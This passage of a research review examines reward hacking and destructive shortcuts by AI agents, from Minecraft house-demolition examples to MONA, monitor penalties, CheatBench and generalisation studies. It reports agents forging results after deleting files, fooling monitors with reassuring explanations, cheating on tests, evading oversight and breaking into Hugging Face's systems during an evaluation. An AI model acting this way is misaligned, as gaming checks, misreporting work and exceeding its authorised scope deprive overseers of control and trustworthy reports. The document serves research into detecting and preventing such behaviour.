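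In a third method, a person or another model watches a recording of the agent and scores it or compares it with another recording. Training then favours the behaviour the judge prefers. An agent that dismantled the house would rank below one that spared it if the judge noticed the damage and gave it more weight than the 80 steps saved.

With step approval, an overseer rates each action by how promising it looks, before anyone knows what it leads to, and the agent learns from that rating instead of from later rewards. The agent could get a bad rating for its first blow at the wall, before any log came loose.

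### A building contest with no reward function

BASALT, the Minecraft competition with human judges, tested imitation and human judgement on a task set in a village. According to AIcrowd's *BuildVillageHouse*, the agent starts with a stone pickaxe, a stone axe and building blocks. It must build a new house in the local style without harming the village, then turn round slowly to show the house. It has 12 minutes, or 14,400 actions, and no program computes a reward.

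The ban on harming the village was written for people. *BEDD* specifies that agents may see only the game's picture, so the ban could affect an agent only through the recordings and feedback it learned from or the code its makers wrote. The people who made the recordings had a longer version of the instructions. Besides the examples of harm, it allowed them to reshape the ground to make space for the house and to break blocks they had misplaced.

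To compare two agents, the organisers showed a judge recordings of both, made from the same starting point. The judges were online workers who had passed a short Minecraft quiz. On the form for the house task, they answered whether each player had harmed the village, then which had chosen the better location, matched the local style better and built the better-looking house, among other questions. Finally, they picked the better player overall or declared a draw, and justified the choice in at least 100 characters. The form had no instructions on how to weigh harm to the village against the quality of the house.

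The organisers turned these choices into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates each player's skill from who beats whom. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the 2022 contest. The scores are relative, so a score of 1 does not mean an agent is half as good as one with a score of 2.

| Player | House task | Average over four tasks |
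|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (winner) | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Organisers' imitation baseline | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp led on this task largely because of hand-written rules. Its agent used trained image classifiers to find a flat place, then followed fixed sequences of actions to build pillars, walls and doors. If the ground was uneven, a script dug or placed blocks to level it. KAIROS came closer to what the organisers had hoped for by combining imitation with a reward model, trained to predict which of two recordings a person would prefer. The advisers gave it a research prize, but its agent scored about the same as the imitation baseline.

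The problems the organisers describe are mostly incompetence. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports little progress on the house task in the first contest, with similar scores for all entries. Judges declared a draw in 80 per cent of comparisons that year and in 44 per cent of house-task comparisons in 2022, though the organisers had also switched to a different pool of judges. Milani and colleagues write that the 2022 entries differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently.

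*BEDD* reports that no learning system outperformed the human players on any of the judges' questions, including the one about harm to the village. It predicts that a random agent would do badly on everything except causing the least harm, presumably because such an agent accomplishes too little to do much damage. A low harm score therefore has to be read alongside a score for the house.

BASALT is weak evidence about destructive shortcuts, because the agent already has its building materials and has little reason to take a neighbour's wall apart. The results are also old. A team of language-model agents finished Minecraft in 2026, so a current entry would probably build a better house, but it might also find more shortcuts.

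One entry from 2021 shows that a judge can be accurate and still not help. The team NotYourRL had no time to collect human preferences, so it generated them by rule. It ranked clips of human players above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model learned to pick the preferred clip more than 80 per cent of the time in all four tasks, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, and the team left it out of its final entry. Shah and colleagues suggest that the examples were easy to tell apart but carried little information about the task. None of the rules covers damage, and the third would favour a later clip of a half-demolished house over an earlier clip of the same house intact.

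### Right answers by wrong steps

The BASALT judges compared whole recordings. In an early test of feedback on individual steps, in 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained language models on maths word problems, with feedback either on the final answer or on each step of the reasoning. Both methods led to similar rates of wrong answers, and feedback on answers needed less labelling. But to get correct steps as well as correct answers, the researchers needed feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback.

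In the log task, an agent that takes eight logs from somebody's wall gets the right result by the wrong steps. A designer who measured only the number of logs would see little benefit from process feedback, even if the feedback had stopped agents from damaging any of the village's houses.

Feedback on steps does not remove the problem if the agent still learns to plan for later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained agents that received a reward at every step and found that they still learned to cheat over several steps. An ordinary RL agent in state s chooses the action a that maximises

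r(s, a) + the discounted rewards it expects afterwards.

An early step can therefore be worth taking only because it sets up a reward later on. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops the second term and puts an overseer's judgement in its place. The agent maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent can still carry out long plans, but the foresight has to come from the overseer.

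Suppose, with invented numbers, that the overseer gives 0.2 for each step towards the forest and −0.2 for each blow at the wall. The first blow earns no log reward, so the agent does better by walking to the forest. But if the agent is standing beside the house with seven logs, taking the eighth from the wall earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while a step towards the forest earns 0.2, so the agent breaks the wall. The agent would leave the wall alone only if the overseer rated the step more than 1 higher than the blow. If the designers gave a reward of 1 for every log, as in Treechop, the agent would face this choice at every log.

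Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA addresses only multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent must combine at least two steps to earn the undeserved reward. It does not address single actions that earn too much reward.

### How MONA performed

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three small environments, using the same rewards for both methods.

The MONA experiment most like a game uses a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box, then pushes both boxes in and collects the reward twice. The agent trained with MONA did not block the camera. The equivalent in a village would be an agent that builds a screen between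 the judge and the house before it starts on the wall. MONA removes the incentive to build the screen, unless the overseer thinks a screen is useful.

In the second environment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote code that did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected what it learned.

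The third environment tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan based on its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary RL, the model learned to describe the same facts in a warmer or colder tone depending on nationality. It scored higher than it could have without that information, and the monitor hardly ever penalised it. With MONA, the model got roughly the best score possible without knowing the nationality.

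MONA stops working if the approval depends on results. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished each task and its score became the approval, and the hidden signals came back. In the village, if an overseer rated each step by letting a copy of the agent play on and counting its logs, the approval would again reward dismantling the house.

These experiments show that MONA can block plans that the overseer does not understand. But dismantling a house for its logs is easy to understand. If the overseer thinks that only the logs matter, it will approve each step, and MONA will train the agent to dismantle the house.

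### When the judge is another model

Nobody can rate 14,400 actions per house by hand, so designers are likely to use a model as the judge. This gives the agent a reason to fool the model. Farquhar and colleagues note that even a MONA agent has an incentive to make its current action look better to the rater than it is.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) measured how serious this problem is in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in three environments with loopholes, ten times for each set-up. In the main environment, the model could pass a coding test by overwriting the function that runs the tests. The researchers reduced the model's reward when a monitor flagged an answer. The monitor was either a larger language model that read the answers or a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained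 model's internal activity.

In most runs the model learned to cheat anyway. Under the language-model judge, it made its cheating answers more reassuring. The share that ended with a block of explanation rose from 5 to 29 per cent, and the share that printed labelled test cases from 5 to 21 per cent. Both features made the judge more likely to miss the cheating. Under the probe, the model first found kinds of cheating that the probe already missed, and later its internal activity shifted so that the probe missed more.

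A monitor's accuracy before training did not predict how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 90 or 70 per cent of the time but made their mistakes at random, and these did as well as the real monitors or better. Under the 90 per cent monitor, cheating has a lower expected score than an honest attempt. The model gets 0.5 points for code that runs and 3 for passing the tests. If the penalty is also 3, a cheating answer has an expected score of 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35 per cent of the time and is wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the time, so its expected score is 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. This advantage holds as long as the model cannot learn which cheats will go unflagged. A real monitor makes the same mistakes repeatedly, so the model can learn during training which cheats it misses.

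Stronger judges were harder to fool, and setting the monitor to flag more answers reduced cheating but caused more false alarms. Cheating was also less common on easier problems. Without any monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hardest problems and in 60 per cent of runs on the easiest. This fits the log task, where an agent with trees close by has less to gain from the wall.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons in the other two environments.

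| Environment | How the model cheats | Change in cheating with the improved judge | Change with the improved probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Agrees with a patient's wrong diagnosis | −23.2 percentage points | −22.4 percentage points |
| Writing biographies | Adds many details, some of them false | −86.2 percentage points | −9 percentage points |

The improved judge reduced cheating in both environments to, or close to, the level of a model trained without the loophole. But with the heaviest penalties, which grew with the monitor's score, 40 per cent of runs produced a model that got almost every answer wrong. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully stopped reward hacking without affecting performance, though the judge in the medical chat seems to have come close.

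All of this evidence comes from one small model answering questions in a single turn. A Minecraft agent acts over thousands of steps, so a judge would have more to check and the agent would have more ways to mislead it. But a missing wall is harder to explain away than a line of code.

### Asking judges for their reasons

A judge's choice between two recordings does not show why the judge made it. A reward model trained on such choices might learn that people like fast agents, when they actually preferred an agent because it left the houses alone. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, therefore also ask the judge for a reason.

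DROPJ was tested in a car-racing game and a harder version with potholes and other cars. A model first learns to simulate the game from old recordings. A person then plays inside the simulation for a few minutes, sometimes driving badly on purpose, which produces clips to compare without any crashes in the actual game. For each pair of clips, the judge says whether each is safe and, if both are, which is better.

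The answer becomes a number μ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the reward model should assign to the first clip being preferred. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest μ = 1 if the first clip is safe and the second is not, and μ = 0.75 if both are safe and the judge merely likes the first better. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that the model gives the two clips. It predicts a preference for the first with probability

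e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

To match μ = 0.75, R₁ has to exceed R₂ by ln 3, or about 1.1. No finite gap is large enough to match μ = 1, so training keeps widening the gap between the two clips' rewards. In the village, preferring the faster of two agents that cut down trees would create a modest difference in reward, while preferring an agent that cuts down trees over one that breaks a house would create a much larger one.

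In experiments with real users, these justifications could make the agent significantly safer or get it to prioritize a hazard that the user cared about. Sometimes they reduced performance or made the agent worse at avoiding other hazards. Kazantzidis and colleagues also offer a proof that reward models trained this way put safety first, in the sense that training gives more weight to the safety judgements. This is a weaker guarantee than a limit on how often the agent will do harm.

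The version of the method with a single safety reason also counts two unsafe clips as a tie. In a village, a judge could not teach the agent that breaking one window is better than destroying the house.

### Objections and replies

Milestone rewards are the easiest to argue against, because VPT earned one for a crafting table that it could not use. The game had not registered any crafting, so the designers could have fixed this by rewarding the act of crafting instead of the item in the inventory. Logs taken from a wall are harder to deal with because they are real logs, so a milestone reward would have to check where each one came from.

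Agents that learn by imitation pick up human habits, including bad ones. VPT raided villages more often after it had learned from recordings of people building houses. Developers can
 try to prevent this by choosing the people and instructing them, as BASALT did when it paid contractors and told them not to harm the village. *BEDD* counts 92 per cent of their 778 attempts at the house task as successes, but only in the sense that the player ended the game manually instead of dying or running out of time. A contractor who knocked a hole in a neighbour's wall and then quit would count as successful, and the organisers did not check every recording. The first contest's recordings were patchier. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021) notes that there were 40 to 80 per task, and that some didn't show the task being completed.

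Judges can also miss damage. A BASALT recording shows what the player saw, so a field trampled behind the player may never appear in it. The judges may not have watched the recordings in full either. They took just over six minutes on average to compare two attempts at the house task, while the contractors took about six and a half minutes to build one house. Unless the agents' recordings were much shorter, many judges must have skipped through them. The organisers had expected a comparison to take 15 minutes and paid a fixed sum for each, so judges gained by hurrying.

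The remedy would be to give judges better evidence, such as a list of every block the agent broke, marking those that belonged to buildings. Judges could read it in seconds, and it would include blocks broken off camera. It would not show whether a villager had agreed to the demolition.

The main complaint against step approval is that it rules out good strategies along with bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary RL. They doubt it could have found AlphaGo's Move 37, because the move surprised human experts. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

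The researchers reply that people can't tell whether a strategy is brilliant or harmful if nobody understands it, so giving it up may be worthwhile. An overseer can also approve plans without being able to devise them, since judging a plan is usually easier than making one. And designers can let the agent plan a few steps ahead by itself. In the grid with the camera, planning further ahead tended to improve the agent's performance but also made it more likely to block the camera. Even when the researchers added a lot of noise to the overseer's ratings, they could find a planning horizon at which the agent did its job without cheating.

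For collecting logs, this drawback should be small because people already know good ways to fell trees. The overseer's time would be a bigger drawback, and having a model rate the steps instead brings back the problems that Wong and colleagues found.

### Changing the world instead

Designers could also leave the reward unchanged and make the shortcut impossible. If the game prevents the agent from breaking the blocks of a house, the house route is worth nothing, while the forest route is still worth 0.37. The designers don't have to choose a penalty or use a judge that the agent could fool. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar precaution in which an agent managing a data centre can act freely within a safe range but cannot leave it.

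If designers mark certain blocks as protected, the agent can still take any they forgot to mark. Protection also prevents changes that people want, such as widening a doorway or repairing a roof.

Recorded ownership is more flexible. The game could store an owner for each item and change the record when the owner gives the item away, which would distinguish gifts from thefts. A reward could then count only the logs and ingots that the agent had a right to. But this approach has the same weakness as protected blocks, because someone has to assign the owners.

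The easiest change is to forbid the damage in the prompt, but this works only for agents that follow instructions, and it sometimes fails even with them. The models Roth and colleagues tested still used some planted loopholes when the prompt forbade hacking, and the Factorio agent, which had console access, cheated despite reminders not to.

Blocking an action is therefore more reliable than forbidding it, as long as the designers can say in advance which actions are wrong, which can be hard. BASALT's animal-pen task also bans harming the village, but it lets players dig up the ground beside a house to make room and kill an animal of the wrong kind if it wanders into their pen. A server that locked every block and protected every animal in the village would prevent some of what the task allows. A human judge can apply those exceptions if the recording shows what happened.

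## Do shortcuts in games predict what agents do to real systems?

Experiments in games can show how a reward comes to favour damage, but how often an agent takes destructive shortcuts in a game is a poor predictor of how often it will take them when working on real systems.

Shortcuts in games could predict real behaviour for two reasons. Models that take shortcuts in games may also tend to take them elsewhere because the same training shaped both behaviours. To test for this correlation, researchers have to measure many models in both settings. Learning to take shortcuts in a game may also cause a model to take more of them elsewhere. Researchers have to test this by changing what a model learns and seeing what else changes.

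Both claims mainly concern language models, because a company can give the same model control of a Minecraft character or access to the company's servers. An Oblivion character can't leave its game, and VPT can only play Minecraft with a keyboard and mouse.

### Why games might predict real behaviour

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up 50 gigabytes on a full server. Compressing old files takes 100 steps, while deleting a colleague's backups takes 20. If a program checks only the free space, the agent faces the same choice as in the log task, with the backups in place of the wall.

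Tasks for training software agents often have gaps of this kind. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated 14,601 tasks for agents that work at the command line, then used another language model to look for flaws. The model flagged 76.4 per cent for checks too weak to ensure that an agent had fully completed the task, and another 10.9 per cent because the agent could find the answer or the tests in its starting files. These figures are one model's judgement, but an agent trained on the repaired tasks scored 65.6 per cent on a separate benchmark, compared with 59.8 per cent for one trained on the originals, perhaps because the repaired tasks had fewer shortcuts to learn.

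*Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that earned reward by retrieving a finished fix from a project's version history or copying working code from a leftover build folder. This resembles taking a finished ingot from a village chest, except that copying leaves the original in place. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an audit in which the software company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. The auditing model classified 63 per cent of the successful solutions as the result of finding a known answer.

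### Why they might not

Breaking blocks is a normal part of Minecraft, so a player who digs through a wall has not necessarily done anything wrong. Server maintenance does not normally involve deleting a colleague's backups. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about both activities and could have learned that they have different rules.

An agent may also treat the game as fiction, and destroy a virtual village but refuse to delete a real database. This would protect the database only if the agent could tell the game from the real system. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites an Anthropic report on a Claude model that kept attacking real targets, arguing that they were simulated.

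Another difference is that when a prompted agent dismantles a house, rewards in the game did not teach it to do so. This counts against the causal claim for today's prompted agents, but not against a correlation, because the model's training affects its behavior both in the game and on a server.

A model can also learn to misbehave in only one setting. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, for answering harmful requests phrased as maths problems and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain language. Over 60 training steps, its rate of harmful answers to new maths-style requests rose from 8 to 82 per cent, while the rate for plain requests barely changed. Developers might similarly teach a model to demolish houses in Minecraft but leave real property alone. However, the experiment penalised harmful answers to plain requests, so it does not show that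 a model would limit its misbehaviour to one setting without such a penalty.

### Deleted documents and a forged result

Ivison and colleagues trained an agent, a model with 9 billion parameters, using outcome rewards alone. It later damaged files during a test task that involved extracting invoice values from a set of financial documents, and it scored zero. They report that the agent accidentally deleted the originals, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the expected output by hand. In its reasoning, the agent noted that the evaluation probably checked only the final state.

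Accidentally deleting the documents was not a destructive shortcut, because it brought the agent no closer to its goal. The agent took a shortcut afterwards, when it forged the result instead of reporting the loss. At a real company, the same accident would have destroyed real documents, and the placeholders could have hidden the loss for a time.

Ivison and colleagues found the case in what they call a light check. They found one other clear example of reward hacking, in which the agent read a cipher's secret key instead of breaking the cipher, and that attempt also scored zero. Two cases from a light check aren't enough to estimate how often this happens, and the researchers leave the connection between their training method and this behaviour to future work.

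### CheatBench

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison between games and other work because it tested nine agents in ten categories, including board games, software engineering and mathematical research. In most categories, the assignment implies that the agent should do its own work, but a planted clue leads to an opportunity to cheat. For example, an agent in a photo-location contest may find a reference to a file containing the photo's coordinates. Noticing the reference is allowed, but trying to read or use the file counts as cheating. One category instead measures whether a model shifts its forecasts towards the user's opinion.

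In the board games, the agent plays chess or Go from a favourable position and can cheat by consulting a game engine. In software engineering, it can cheat by looking for the existing fix. The overall score is the average of all ten categories.

| Agent | Board games | Software engineering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 10% | 46% |
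| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 0% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 53% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 0% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 5% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 15% | 78% |

Among these nine agents, cheating at board games did not predict cheating in software work. The correlation between the two columns is about −0.27, where 1 means they rise together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. With so few agents, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.5, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. But ranking these agents by their behaviour in games would have been badly wrong for several of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, never cheated at board games but cheated in every episode of five other categories.

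The comparison is limited because chess and Go are not open-world games and the two categories count cheating differently. A software task counts as cheating if the agent cheats in any recorded attempt. CheatBench also doesn't measure whether an agent avoids damage, since consulting an engine or reading an old fix destroys nothing. It measures whether the agent respects an implied rule.

In a separate chess test, Phan and colleagues greatly reduced cheating by replacing a sentence about beating the best chess algorithms with one about measuring chess ability "with other players". GPT-6 Astra's rate of cheating fell from 90 to 15 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30 per cent to zero. Each figure comes from 20 games. They argue that the original sentence set an obviously impossible task, which left the agents unsure what was expected.

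Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompts in the main benchmark lowered GPT-6 Astra's overall score from 47.4 to 2.8 per cent, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 74.9 to 58.9 per cent.

Agents cheated more often in episodes where they said they suspected a test (74.6 per cent) than in the others (62.3 per cent). But this comparison can't rule out that suspicion restrains cheating, because finding the planted clue gives an agent both a reason to suspect a test and an opportunity to cheat.

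### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its account of the incident, which Phan and colleagues cite, OpenAI says the agents were running with reduced safeguards and identifies reward gaming as a contributing factor.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August 2026. Khursheed and colleagues, citing METR, report that the agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Rogero, citing both OpenAI and METR, writes that the agents were apparently trying to cheat on the tests they had been given.

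The incident shows that agents can damage real systems, apparently for the sake of a test result. Showing that a game would have predicted the attack would also require earlier results from the same agents in a game.

### Do minor reward hacks lead to worse ones?

The causal claim has more direct evidence. Several groups have taught a model to exploit one kind of task and then tested it on another, though none used an open-world game.

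*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises to high-harm reward hacking* (2025) used 8,993 tasks written by a language model. Each task describes how the reward works and makes clear that the possible hack is unethical or forbidden, and the model given the task replies with a list of commands. In one example, a drone inspecting a burnt warehouse earns a point for every hot spot it detects. It can start new fires with a welding torch, then delete the log entries that would lead to a penalty. Starting the fires would be a destructive shortcut, because it earns points without an honest search and damages the building.

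The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on hacks that caused only minor harm, such as giving a forecast that gets somebody caught in the rain. It then hacked far more often on tasks where hacking caused serious harm. In another comparison, they trained it only on tasks without oversight, and it more often took steps to evade oversight when necessary.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a game in which a model has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, but can also edit the program that checks the answer. The researchers first trained models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, roughly 1.2 per cent of which were cheats, and then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for passing the check. One model ended up cheating in more than 96 per cent of cases. The researchers then tested three models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming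 problems.

Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b with RL in coding environments that had loopholes. They then tested it on programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating.

| Model | What it learned to exploit | What researchers tested | Hacking before | Hacking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Tasks where hacking does minor harm | Tasks where hacking does serious harm | 28% | 78% |
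| GPT-4.1 | Tasks without oversight | Tasks where hacking requires evading oversight | 23% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | The number game | HumanEval | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | The number game | HumanEval | 3% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Coding environments with loopholes | Programming tasks with contradictory tests | 3% | 38% |

The HumanEval figures are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests, not of all attempts.

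The increases are large, but the training and test tasks were often alike. All of the tasks given to GPT-4.1 were synthetic and shared a structure, so the model may partly have learned to find the highest score in that format. Human reviewers also found that only 88 per cent of the hackable tasks worked reliably as intended.

The number game and HumanEval both involve code, but the models cheated differently in each. In the game they learned to override the checking program, while on HumanEval they wrote answers that fitted only the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the models learned a general tendency to exploit rewards. Cheating in the game seems to have caused much of the increase on HumanEval. When the researchers penalised it during training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate on HumanEval fell from 38 to as low as 15 per cent. The researchers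 leave open whether such habits spread beyond code.

Other results suggest that hacking spreads unevenly. Hacking by gpt-oss-20b rose only slightly on two further tests, although it already hacked often on one of them, which left less room for an increase. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking from one coding problem to another, while the GPT-OSS family does so much more readily. Qwen3-8B was also the least affected of the three models that Khalifa and colleagues tested on HumanEval, reaching 17 per cent. A result for one model family may therefore not hold for another.

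Rogero describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned reward hacking also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable reduced this effect, though Rogero notes that the method has gaps and nobody fully understands why it works.

This last result matters for games because Minecraft players are normally allowed to break blocks. A model that learned to dismantle houses as a legitimate move might be less destructive in other settings than one that learned to do it knowing that people objected. But permission may not be enough, since Khursheed and colleagues cite later research in which documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misbehaviour once a model had learned to hack.

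### From a game to a workplace

Games are useful for studying how destructive shortcuts arise because the incentive to take them has the same form in a game village as on a real server. Researchers can move a house, change a penalty or hide an action from a judge, then see what the agent does without risking real property. If a remedy fails in a simple game world, developers have good reason not to rely on it in real systems.

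Predicting how often an agent will take shortcuts is much harder, because the rate can depend on its instructions and software. In the chess test, one sentence changed the result substantially. When Phan and colleagues ran Muse Spark 1.3 with a general-purpose harness instead of its maker's, its average rate of cheating rose from 41.6 to 96.6 per cent. A model used as a company's agent will have different instructions and tools than it has in Minecraft.

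How often an agent takes shortcuts also depends on how often they are available, as with the houses in the paired-world test. A workplace may offer far fewer shortcuts than a game in which researchers have planted them.

Studying real use avoids some of these problems. According to Rogero, the research organisation Transluce examined transcripts of people using coding agents for signs that the agents had exaggerated their success or weakened checks on their work. It classed nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts as severe. That rate is more useful to an employer than one from a game, although it doesn't cover destruction of property.

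An agent that behaves well in games may still cheat at other tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in CheatBench's board games, but it cheated in 62 per cent of the mathematical research episodes.

### What a direct test would look like

To test the causal claim, researchers could train two copies of a language model by RL in the same Minecraft worlds, each with a house nearer than the forest. Both copies would be rewarded for collecting eight logs. The first would get the reward however it collected them, and the second only if the house was still standing. Both would get the same amount of training, but only the first could be rewarded for demolishing the house.

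The researchers would then give both copies jobs, such as freeing up disk space, on an isolated imitation of a company's server. Each server would contain a colleague's backups, clearly marked as needed, and the copy could finish the job more slowly without deleting them. If the copy that had learned to demolish houses deleted the backups more often, its training in the game would be the likely cause. If one copy deleted them in 10 per cent of jobs and the other in 20 per cent, the researchers would need about 200 jobs per copy for a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to repeat the training several times, because two runs of the same training can produce different habits.

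A third copy could receive the same reward as the first and be told that the houses were there for players to dismantle. If the third copy left the backups intact and the first did not, this would suggest that a model's beliefs about an act affect whether the habit spreads to other settings.

Researchers could test for a correlation by running many existing models through the same Minecraft worlds and server jobs, with no new training, and comparing each model's rate of damage in the two settings. They would need about 30 models for a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5.

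None of the experiments described here does either of these things. Countdown-Code comes closest because its models learned to cheat in a game and then cheated on other tasks, but the game was about arithmetic and both settings involved code. It is unclear whether anyone has run a direct test with an open-world game.
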